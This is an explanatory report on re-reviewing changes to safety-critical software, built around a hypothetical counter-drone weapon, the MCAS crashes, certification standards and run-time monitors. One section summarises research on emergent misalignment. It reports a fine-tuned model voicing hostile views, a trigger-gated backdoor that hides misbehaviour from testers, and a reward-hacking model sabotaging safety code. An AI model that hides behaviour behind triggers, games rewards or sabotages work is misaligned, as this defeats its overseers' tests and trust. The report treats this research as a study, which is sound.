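In Memorandum 11, signed on June 5, 2026, the White House gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on reporting by The Washington Post. The 2023 version is therefore the latest known public text, although the department may have a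 newer one internally.

It is hard to predict how an update would change the five triggers. In September the United States and Russia forced negotiators to remove a draft UN framework's requirement that people review AI-selected targets, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Adevărul suggests this may indicate how Washington will treat its own rules. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, doubted that anyone had analysed the risks of a rewrite on such a short deadline. None of the letter's six questions is about the point at which a modified weapon needs a new review. The annual reviews would be a good time to define that point.

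### How a flight-control function outgrew its safety assessment

The best-documented failure to re-examine a change comes from civil aviation, even though its rules are better. The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose points steeply up, the engine housings generate extra lift, and the control column becomes lighter to pull than regulations allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

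In the original design, MCAS worked only in tight turns at high speed. It acted only when the g-force was high and a sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air also gave a high reading. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic", because they assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds.

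In early 2016, test flights revealed similar handling trouble at low speed, close to a stall, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. A stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the engineers raised the limit on its movement to about 2.5 degrees, roughly four times the original. They also removed the requirement for high g-force, because a slow approach to a stall doesn't produce it. Each change made sense for the low-speed problem, but together they meant that a single faulty angle sensor could push the nose down hard at low altitude, and could do it again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

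The FAA told The New York Times in 2019 that this had not led to another safety assessment because the change did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency took to be high-speed cruise. Change impact analysis is meant to inform this kind of sorting decision. The agency compared the low-speed extension with the worst case of the old function and found nothing worse, but that worst case was based on a weaker function with two triggers.

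Official reviews later found several gaps. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation (2020) found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of regulators from several countries, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed. The FAA had received information in fragments, which went to separate groups. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), Boeing had simulated unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it, so its test pilots never faced the stick shaker and the conflicting airspeed and altitude warnings that came with a real failure. A committee of the House of Representatives (2020) found that in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds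 to respond and called the result catastrophic.

On October 29, 2018, an angle sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. The faulty reading caused MCAS to push the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Another 157 died on March 10, 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a sensor failure again triggered MCAS. Regulators then grounded the fleet. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once per event.

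Boeing had recorded the new limit and tested the new handling, and some FAA staff knew about it, but nobody returned to the hazard assessment to consider the enlarged function as a whole and work out what would happen if its one remaining sensor failed. Under US rules, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, so an accurate rating of "catastrophic" would have ruled out the design. The international panel recommended changing the certification rules so that engineers evaluate every change at the level of the whole aircraft.

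MCAS is only partly a case of drift, because Boeing quadrupled the limit in a single redesign, before the aircraft was approved. The change would have been harder to notice if Boeing had raised the limit by 0.2 degrees in each of ten software updates, because each request would have looked more harmless than the real one did.

### Why learned components are hard to trace

An investigator can reconstruct the MCAS failure on paper because the software's dependencies are explicit. MCAS read a particular sensor and moved a particular surface, and an engineer who had followed those connections would have found the danger. Modular code can be traced this way because each part has defined inputs and outputs. If the launch software never reads the date format on the maintenance screen, directly or indirectly, changing that format cannot affect a launch. The exception is when parts affect each other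 through shared memory or processing time, but engineers know to look for this.

A learned component has few such internal boundaries. Suppose a simple model scores objects on two features, steadiness of flight and heat from a motor, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies steadiness by 0.4 and heat by 0.5, then adds the results. A model aircraft with steadiness 0.9 and heat 0.2 scores 0.46. A gliding gull with steadiness 0.8 and no heat scores 0.32.

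Now a tired annotator labels the model aircraft as hostile. Training raises each multiplier in proportion to how strongly the aircraft shows that feature, say by 0.2 times the feature's value. The multiplier for steadiness rises from 0.40 to 0.58, and the one for heat from 0.50 to 0.54. The model aircraft now scores 0.63, in line with its new label. The batch contained no gulls, but the gull's score also rises, from 0.32 to 0.46, because the gull shares the aircraft's steadiness.

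With two multipliers, an engineer could predict this. In a real network, nearly every training example adjusts nearly all the weights, and no list exists of which weights deal with gulls. Researchers can estimate how much training on one recording will change the score of another, but the estimates become unreliable over a long training run, and someone still has to choose which pairs to check. Tracing therefore works before and after the learned component, but not inside it. For that component, a change impact analysis should record that retraining could affect any output and that only tests can narrow this down.

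### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on language models show how far such effects can reach. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or people. Yet when asked eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. The retrained model's rate was considerably lower on a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed beforehand, so 20% is not typical of its answers overall.

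In comparison runs, training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class had little if any. The model therefore seems to have generalised from deceiving a user more than from writing bad code. In another run, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Its answers to other questions then turned hostile only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have passed that version.

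Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*) also produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports. Their models gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time, and some were small enough to run on a phone. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) traced much of the effect to an internal pattern associated with toxic characters in fiction and other text, and found that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) showed that the effect can arise without anyone supplying bad examples. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training later sabotaged code for safety research in 12% of trials.

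These experiments used models that write text, and most of them trained the models on deliberately bad data. A classifier of birds and drones doesn't imitate characters, and nothing suggests that a few mislabelled model aircraft in its training data would make it act against its operators. The result applies more directly to an analyst's tool that runs on a language model. A change request for the first experiment would have described it as "additional training on programming examples", and a sensible engineer would have repeated little besides the programming tests. The subject of the new training data is therefore a poor guide to which tests to repeat for any learned component.

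### Sorting five changes

The board can handle each change request for the counter-drone system in one of three ways. It can call the change minor, in which case the team records it and runs the routine tests. It can call the change major, which requires a full impact analysis and a repeat of every affected test. Or it can send the change back to the official who approved the system.

A new date format on the maintenance computer is a minor change. The computer receives data from the weapon and cannot send any back, so nothing between the radar and the interceptor can depend on the format. But mechanics use the dates to decide when to recalibrate the radar, and they could read 03/04 as a date in March or April, so the release note should mention the new format.

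**Lowering the decision threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 is a major change.** It alters one number and no code, much like the new limit for MCAS. Testers can estimate the effect from stored scores. If the reference test set has 10,000 non-hostile objects and 40 of them score between 0.80 and 0.85, the rate of false declarations rises from 1.0% to 1.4%. Safety engineers then have to reopen the hazard assessment, because operators will have more launches to stop and the same few seconds for each. The board should also see how many more hostile drones the system would catch, since the threshold may be worth lowering.

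**The monthly retraining is a major change unless a plan agreed in advance covers it.** The new model's false-declaration rate is 1.05%, under the 1.2% ceiling that the official set at first approval. The data sources and the edition of the labelling rules are unchanged, so the retraining stays within the plan. Without a plan, the board should call every retraining major, however small the measured difference, because nobody can trace what else has changed inside the model.

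**A move from the desert to a coastal airfield** goes back to the official even though no files change, because the old test results no longer describe the place where the weapon will work. Suppose large birds make up 5% of the non-hostile objects in the reference test set, and the system wrongly declares 4% of them hostile, against 0.84% of the other non-hostile objects. The overall rate of false declarations is then 1.0%, which is the rate the official accepted. If large birds make up 40% of the non-hostile objects at the new airfield, the same software will have a rate of about 2.1%.

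**Shortening the veto window from six seconds to one needs to go back to the official, and probably on to senior review.** The programmer requesting the change wants interceptors to meet fast drones further from the runway, which is a good reason. But the system is exempt from senior review only because an operator can intervene in time, and hardly anyone can recognise an airliner on camera and press a button within a second. With the shorter window, the system is arguably no longer an operator-supervised weapon under the directive. The programme would then have to submit it to the three senior officials before development and again before fielding, or leave the window at six seconds.

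## Certifying the software and confining what a change can affect

Once a board classifies a change as major, engineers must repeat some of the work done to get the system approved. How much they repeat depends on what evidence the approval was based on and how far the effects of a change in one part of the system can spread to others.

### What a certificate covers

Civil aviation authorities certify software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment. When the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies one of these products, its approval covers the exact version of the software. A company that installs the same program in another aircraft has to show that the assumptions behind the approval still hold there. The certificate means that the applicant produced the required evidence and the authority accepted it, not that the program is free of errors.

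The arrangements for cars and weapons are looser. European authorities approve vehicle types, while American carmakers declare that their vehicles meet federal rules. An American weapons programme relies mostly on its own chain of command, in which officials accept the remaining risk in writing. Greater risks must be accepted by more senior officials.

### Aircraft software under DO-178C

Engineers who follow DO-178C first establish the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. They use that effect to assign the software one of five levels, and the level determines how much work they must do.

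| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Structural coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition shown to matter |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Engineers link each system requirement to more detailed requirements, each of those to the lines of code that implement it, and each requirement to the tests that check it. They can follow the links in either direction to find missing tests and suspicious code that no requirement calls for. When a programmer later changes a line, the links show which requirements and tests to revisit, so the laborious paperwork for the first approval makes later changes easier.

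Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose the counter-drone system's launch software has to meet this standard, and one requirement is to launch if the object is declared hostile and is either inside the inner zone or heading for the runway. The programmer mistakenly types "and" instead of "or". A tester tries one object that meets all three conditions and another that meets none. The program correctly launches at the first and not at the second. These two tests run every statement and produce both possible decisions, but they don't reveal the error.

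Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition can change the result on its own. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Declared hostile | Inside inner zone | Heading for runway | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Launch |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No launch |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No launch |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Launch |

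Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the object is declared hostile, tests 1 and 3 only in whether it is inside the zone, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether it is heading for the runway. The faulty program fails tests 1 and 4. The method can need as few as 21 tests for a decision with 20 conditions, while testing every combination would take more than a million.

Fixed requirements also give some protection against release drift. If the launch command must arrive within 50 milliseconds and ten patches each add four milliseconds of delay, the tenth has to meet the same deadline as the first. This protects only behaviour covered by a written requirement.

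### Cars: faults, and harm without a fault

ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous work. Engineers rate how badly people could be hurt (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard uses a table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. If the steering locks at motorway speed, people could die (3), cars drive on motorways all the time (4), and hardly any driver could recover (3), so the total is 10 and the hazard is level D.

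The third rating depends on the driver. A failure that most drivers could correct becomes uncontrollable without one, so a company that removes the driver may have to raise the level assigned to software it has not changed. Shortening the operator's veto window in the counter-drone system has much the same effect.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a coding error, while ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road, even though no component had broken. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. At each switch, it stopped using her earlier positions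 to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not allow for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet, then either fix the design or restrict where the car may drive. They assume that their list of dangers will never be complete, so they keep searching after release. This makes the standard better suited to field drift than DO-178C, although it cannot guarantee that anyone will find a new danger before it causes an accident.

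UL 4600, first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case, which starts with a claim such as "the system very rarely attacks light aircraft at this base". Narrower claims support that one, for example that the false-declaration rate for light aircraft is below a stated limit. Evidence such as a test report supports the narrower claims. The case also lists its assumptions and the safety performance indicators that would reveal a false assumption. If the board approves a new camera, engineers can trace the argument upward from the old camera's tests to find every claim that has lost its support.

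A safety case is only reliable if the people preparing it question whether the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years. A team could easily make the same assumption about a system that has gone through twelve monthly updates without an accident.

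### Weapons under MIL-STD-882E

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), gives software a criticality index from 1 to 5, based on the severity of the possible accident and the degree of control the software has. The degree of control ranges from having no effect on safety to controlling dangerous hardware when nobody can intervene in time. The standard does not start from the likelihood of software failure because nobody can estimate that well for a single function. Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing, while index 4 requires only safety testing.

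The worst accident the counter-drone system's launch function could cause is an interceptor hitting a light aircraft, which the standard rates as catastrophic because people would die. The software launches the interceptor by itself, but the operator has six seconds to stop the launch. If safety engineers accept that six seconds is enough, the function falls in the standard's second-highest control category, semi-autonomous. (This label describes a software function and does not change the weapon's category under Directive 3000.09.) Catastrophic severity and semi-autonomous control give index 1.

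With a veto window of one second, the function would move to the highest category, "autonomous", but its index would still be 1, which already requires the most rigorous work. The standard therefore doesn't help anyone notice this change.

A tool that only informs an analyst's decisions has a software criticality index of 3, even when a mistake could kill someone. If analysts stop checking its suggestions, the tool in effect controls the outcome, and the safety work done on it is no longer rigorous enough. A safety engineer would have to notice that analysts had stopped checking and reclassify the tool.

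A programme that skips the work for index 1 must record a high risk and put it to the programme manager for a decision. Software that cannot meet the requirements may therefore still be approved, with its risk on record, and a commander's urgent need for it may outweigh the missing evidence.

### Where a learned component breaks the assumptions

All these methods assume, to different degrees, that somebody has written down what the software should do. For a learned component, most of that description is in the training data. No requirement specifies how a gull's wing differs from a quadcopter's arm. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, from three aerospace companies, note that engineers also cannot link requirements directly to weights that nobody can read. A team can still set a requirement for the whole component, such as a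 false-declaration rate below 1.2%, but it can't divide that requirement into smaller ones and check each against a piece of the network.

Structural coverage fails more completely. In ordinary code, images of a gull and a drone may take different branches, so testing with only one leaves the other's branch untested. In a typical neural network, both images pass through the same multiplications and additions with the same weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. One picture of an empty sky could therefore give complete coverage of a model that classifies every gull as hostile. Coverage still helps to check the ordinary code that performs the network's calculations.

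Testers cannot make up for this by trying every input. The number of possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits. Most of these images are noise, but nobody has a list of the ones a camera could capture over an air base.

EASA's guidance expects tests to cover the whole operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. To make this possible for a small problem, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of each condition into bins. Its example, VerticalCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. With 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed and 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest, even this small problem has more than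 six million combinations. The researchers removed combinations that were physically impossible or could not lead to a collision, which cut the total by about 60%, and then listed the remaining ones that no test had reached.

The list is valuable because it shows testers where they have no evidence. But a combination counts as covered after one test, and Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as a precondition for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it. The method also needs conditions that engineers can express as numbers or put in order, such as altitude and closing speed. "Looks like a hostile drone" is not such a condition, so for the counter-drone camera the method could cover distance, light and angle but not the variety of objects.

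Because the model can also behave slightly differently on the weapon's own computer, the tests that count are those on the fielded hardware.

### The new standards at the end of 2026

Standards bodies have worked on this gap since 2019, but the main aviation standard is still unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, are preparing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31.

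The first edition will not allow learning in service. The 2025 draft covers only models trained in advance on labelled examples and kept fixed in use. It also goes no higher than level C, so engineers cannot use it where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is left for a later edition, and EUROCAE plans a June 2027 report on what is missing.

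EASA is writing its own rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, and an expanded concept paper on June 3, 2026 (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments on the proposal closed in March and that the agency had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The concept paper, which is a consultation draft, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present.

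In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that continuous learning during operations is "not permitted in certified environments". Engineers must retrain the model offline and introduce the new one through a controlled, documented change. Like the draft standard, EASA will at first exclude components at levels A and B.

Without a general rule in place, the FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, meets existing regulations. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The FAA, too, intends to begin with models that do not change after deployment. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency worries about the joint standard's emphasis on how engineers develop a model and wants more evidence about the model they deploy. If a model is retrained every month, evidence about a careful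 training process might carry over to the next version, but evidence about the deployed model has to be new each time. Given how much two training runs on the same data can differ, the FAA's emphasis seems safer for monthly updates.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on the safety of AI in cars to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers how to choose and check data, argue that the remaining errors are tolerable, and monitor the system after release. It is a preliminary ISO document without the force of law, so it cannot by itself authorise a car to learn on the road. Countries that apply UN Regulation 156 require each update to be assessed, and a car that altered its own model while driving would arguably leave no opportunity for that assessment.

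No comparable public standard exists for learned components in weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not forbid a weapon to learn in service, but testers must evaluate the weapon again if machine learning changes how it operates. In practice, this requirement makes continuous learning nearly impossible to approve.

The aviation rules keep a model from changing between approvals, but they do not prevent it from drifting from one release to the next. They also limit how critical a model's task can be, which should concern weapon makers. Even once published, the new aviation standard would not cover a classifier whose mistake could bring down a light aircraft.

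### Partitions and fixed limits

Engineers can limit the damage a component does even if nobody can fully verify it. The oldest way is partitioning, in which an operating system gives each program its own region of memory and share of processor time, and hardware blocks access to anything else. A crash in the maintenance screen then cannot delay a launch command. After changing a program, engineers retest it and its connections to others, while the tests of the remaining programs usually stay valid. Multicore processors weaken this separation because their cores share memory channels, so engineers have to measure how much one program can slow another.

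Partitioning keeps programs from interfering with each other, but it doesn't stop one from passing wrong information to another. For example, the launch program will act on a mistaken score of 0.93 for a gull, because the score arrives as a properly formed message through an approved channel.

Limits on place and time work regardless of the score. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, or else to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A fixed area also prevents the approved operating conditions from expanding gradually. Without one, a unit might use the weapon to protect a slightly longer stretch of road each month until it is operating over a village that no tester considered.

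### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor, a simple and separately verified component, enforces such limits during operation by overriding a complex component that exceeds them. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the basic design, the simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system, while a less capable but thoroughly verified controller stands by. Decision logic checks the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can put the system in a state from which it can't safely recover. ASTM F3269, a standard first published in 2017, applies the idea to aircraft. The complex function can have less evidence of safety than the monitor and the backup controller, which need evidence in proportion to the danger.

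The difficult part is deciding when to intervene. If a monitor waits until an aircraft reaches a boundary, it is too late to turn. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position, in their case a level 180-degree turn. It calculates the smallest margin *h* that would remain to any limit during that turn. Then it mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

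command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−β*h*) while *h* is positive, and λ = 1 otherwise.

The number β sets how late and how sharply the monitor takes over. If β is 0.01 per metre, the backup's share is 100% when the margin is zero, about 37% at 100 metres and under 1% at 500 metres, so the pilot notices nothing far from the boundary.

The researchers tested the monitor on the X-62A, a modified F-16 of the US Air Force, in September 2024. Over 14 test points, it had to enforce limits on g-force, altitude and position while a pilot tried to break them. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between the two. In the g-force test the aircraft exceeded the limits by fractions of a g, because its control surfaces respond with a slight delay. The monitor's model of the aircraft also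 ignores wind. For both reasons, engineers should set the monitor's limits somewhat inside the limits that the aircraft must not exceed.

A human, not an AI, flew the aircraft in all these tests. The results are still useful because the monitor's guarantee is supposed to hold for any commands, and a pilot who is trying to break it tests it hard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety study for a hypothetical flight test, describes a plan to test the monitor with both a scripted controller and the neural network. Evidence from the scripted tests would remain valid after someone retrained the network.

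### A monitor for the counter-drone system

The makers of the counter-drone system put a monitor between the launch software and the interceptors. It allows a launch only if the target is within 3 kilometres of the base and below 300 metres, fewer than four interceptors have taken off in the past minute, and the commander has renewed permission within the past 12 hours. It takes the target's position directly from the radar and never reads the hostility score.

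The monitor also tracks each interceptor in flight. An interceptor flies at 50 metres per second and needs 200 metres to turn back. Its estimated position may be off by 30 metres, and the interceptor travels another 25 metres in the half second the monitor takes to react. The monitor must therefore order it back at least 255 metres before the boundary. In this example the monitor is about 2,000 lines of ordinary code, which engineers can trace and cover with tests to level A.

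A month later, the makers retrain the learned component. Much of the earlier evidence remains valid because of the monitor. Without it, the makers would have to consider that the new model might send interceptors after anything the radar can detect.

| Evidence from the first approval | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Requirements, code review and coverage tests of the monitor | Keep, if its hash is unchanged |
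| Flights showing that interceptors turn back in time | Keep, if the interceptors and their guidance are unchanged |
| Tests of the launch limit and the 12-hour permission | Keep |
| Test that the operator's stop command works | Keep, with a short check of the assembled system |
| Time the model needs to score an object | Repeat |
| False declarations and missed drones on the reference test set | Repeat |
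| Hazard assessment for wrong targets inside the zone | Review with the new results |

The saving depends on the monitor being independent of the learned component. If the makers later let the monitor ignore anything the learned component classifies as an "obvious bird", every retraining could change the monitor's behavior too. The justification for a limit can also depend on the model. If safety engineers accepted four launches a minute because false declarations were rare, a worse model would need a lower limit.

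A monitor for a weapon also has no entirely safe backup action. A monitor for an aircraft can make it turn around and fly level. Blocking an interceptor protects anyone in the target, but it may let a hostile drone reach the base. The makers need to test for wrongly blocked launches as carefully as for wrongly permitted ones.

### Rapid changes on the X-62A

The X-62A shows how much confinement can speed up software changes. Learned components flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 as part of the Air Combat Evolution programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. DefenseScoop (2024) gives the same figures and dates the flights to between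 December 2022 and September 2023, but it relies on the programme's own update and so does not independently confirm the figures.

The average is nearly 4,800 changed lines per flight. Neither account divides the total between the learned components and the ordinary code around them. The turnaround time is more informative. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, quotes an official from a related programme on the same aircraft as saying the team could fly an AI agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems. The official credited this to the design of the aircraft's safety trips.

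These trips are a form of run-time monitor. They check more than 200 limits, and when the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the experimental controls, steady the aircraft and hand control to a safety pilot, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. The Air Force had proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for AI in 2022. Engineers could replace the AI between flights because the safety system stayed the same.

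Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the AI themselves. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights, but this does not cover the programme's other flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and later flew nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

An AI agent on the X-62 VISTA used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft, in flights that Aerospace Testing International dates to April 2026. The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. A parallel campaign tested constraints meant to keep AI within limits that the operator sets.

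The case is good evidence that, with a stable monitor, developers can change a learned component often without losing the aircraft. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the published accounts give the number of flights and changed lines of code but do not compare how the first and last versions behaved. The tests also had unusually strong safeguards. They used a safety pilot, which an interceptor has no room for, and they progressed from easy manoeuvres to hard ones, which a unit under attack cannot do. The AI also did not have to work out whether the other aircraft was an enemy, because that was already known.

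### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor can establish that a target is 2.1 kilometres from the base and 180 metres up, but not that it is a hostile drone. This limit matters much more for weapons than for collision avoidance, because whether an attack is lawful depends on what the target is. A car should avoid hitting a pedestrian, a cow or a parked van, so its monitor doesn't need to tell them apart.

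A monitor therefore limits where mistakes happen and how quickly they follow one another, but not how often the model makes them. Suppose the first version wrongly declares 100 objects in the reference test set hostile, and 30 of them were outside the launch limits when recorded. The monitor would block those 30 and allow 70 launches. If a later version wrongly declares 150 objects hostile, with the same share outside the limits, the monitor would allow 105 launches, because the extra 35 would also be inside the zone and within the rules.

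Engineers can add simple checks that rule out some targets. The monitor could block launches at anything that broadcasts a civil aircraft's transponder signal. This would protect most airliners, but not light aircraft without transponders, and an enemy could fit its drones with fake transponders. The monitor could also block launches at anything far too large or too fast to be a small drone. The system still needs the learned component because no simple, verifiable test can confirm that a target is hostile.

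The system could also require two separately trained models to agree. If each wrongly declares 1% of non-hostile objects hostile and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 0.01% of those objects. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If they share 60% of their errors, as in the earlier example of two training runs, requiring agreement lowers the rate only to 0.6%. The system would also miss every hostile drone that either model failed to recognise. Different sensors would probably help more than a second model, since a gull that looks like a quadcopter on camera makes no motor noise.

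However good the monitor is, the makers still have to measure how well the model identifies targets after each retraining. In the field, the main independent check on a target's identity is the operator looking at the camera picture, and practice drift can weaken that check.

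## Independent technical review and legal review

The people who test a retrained model usually also built it or report to someone who has promised a delivery date. They rarely falsify results, but they more often explain away awkward ones, for example by deciding that a gull was too far from the camera to count. Aerospace companies, carmakers and armed forces therefore have other people examine the evidence before a release, and some states have lawyers examine new weapons. How well these reviewers catch drift depends mostly on which versions they see and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

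### What makes a reviewer independent

An independent reviewer did not build the system and does not answer to those who did. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Independent data matters just as much for a learned component.

Independent review requires, at minimum, reviewers who did not build the system. An engineer who wrote the labelling rules for the counter-drone system will interpret a blurred picture the same way the annotators did, and so will probably not notice that a rule is wrong. Reviewers can report bad news more safely if the manager responsible for the delivery date does not decide their pay. If the review also has its own budget, a programme that has overspent cannot save money by shortening it. With their own test data, reviewers can discover what the developers left out. If the developers choose every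 test recording, a reviewer can check the arithmetic but will not find out that hardly any of the recordings show gulls at dusk.

An independent reviewer may need weeks to learn how the tracker passes an object's history to the learned component, and may miss a fault that one of the developers' colleagues would spot at once. Most industries therefore require more independence only where a failure would do more harm.

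### Who appoints the reviewers and what they can stop

The table compares five arrangements, from the least separate to the most.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the reviewers | What they see | Whether they can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software, DO-178C | The company that develops the software | The requirements, code or tests they have to verify | Not alone, but the aviation authority can withhold approval if an objective is unmet |
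| Cars, ISO 26262 | The carmaker or its supplier | Safety documents, including the hazard analysis and the safety case | They can recommend rejection, and the manufacturer decides |
| NASA's Independent Verification and Validation programme | The programme itself, which sits outside the projects it reviews | Requirements, designs, code and tests of the most critical software | No, but they can take a dispute to the agency's safety officials |
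| The US Navy's weapon safety review board | The Navy, from its own technical organisations | The weapon's hazard analyses, software safety work and test results | They can withhold agreement, and a senior official can accept the risk and go ahead |
| The Pentagon's operational test office | The president appoints the director, with the Senate's consent | Any Defense Department record the director considers necessary | They can block a test and delay full production, but cannot veto a weapon |

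DO-178C requires independence for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, but for only 18 at level B, five at level C and two at level D. For verification, independence means only that someone other than the developer of an item checks it, and that person can work alongside the developer and report to the same manager.

ISO 26262 is stricter about management. At its lowest grade of independence, the reviewer only has to be a different person from whoever did the work. At the middle grade, the reviewer must come from a team with a different immediate superior, and at the highest, from a department or organisation with separate management, resources and authority over release. More dangerous systems usually need a higher grade. But the review of the impact analysis, in which engineers decide whether a product is new or merely modified, needs the highest grade even for the least dangerous systems.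 This is sensible, because a mistake in that analysis can cause most of the later checks to be skipped.

NASA's reviewers work mainly from a centre in West Virginia that the agency opened in 1993, after the Challenger accident. NASA headquarters pays for most of their work, so a project cannot save money by dismissing them. The Navy set up its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after a rocket accidentally fired on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal in 1967, starting a fire that killed 134 people. A separate panel of software specialists now advises the board.

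The test office has the strongest legal protection of the five. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the president to choose the director without regard to party and to tell Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The current statute, as copied in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, also makes the staff independent of every official responsible for buying weapons and lets the director send observers to any operational test.

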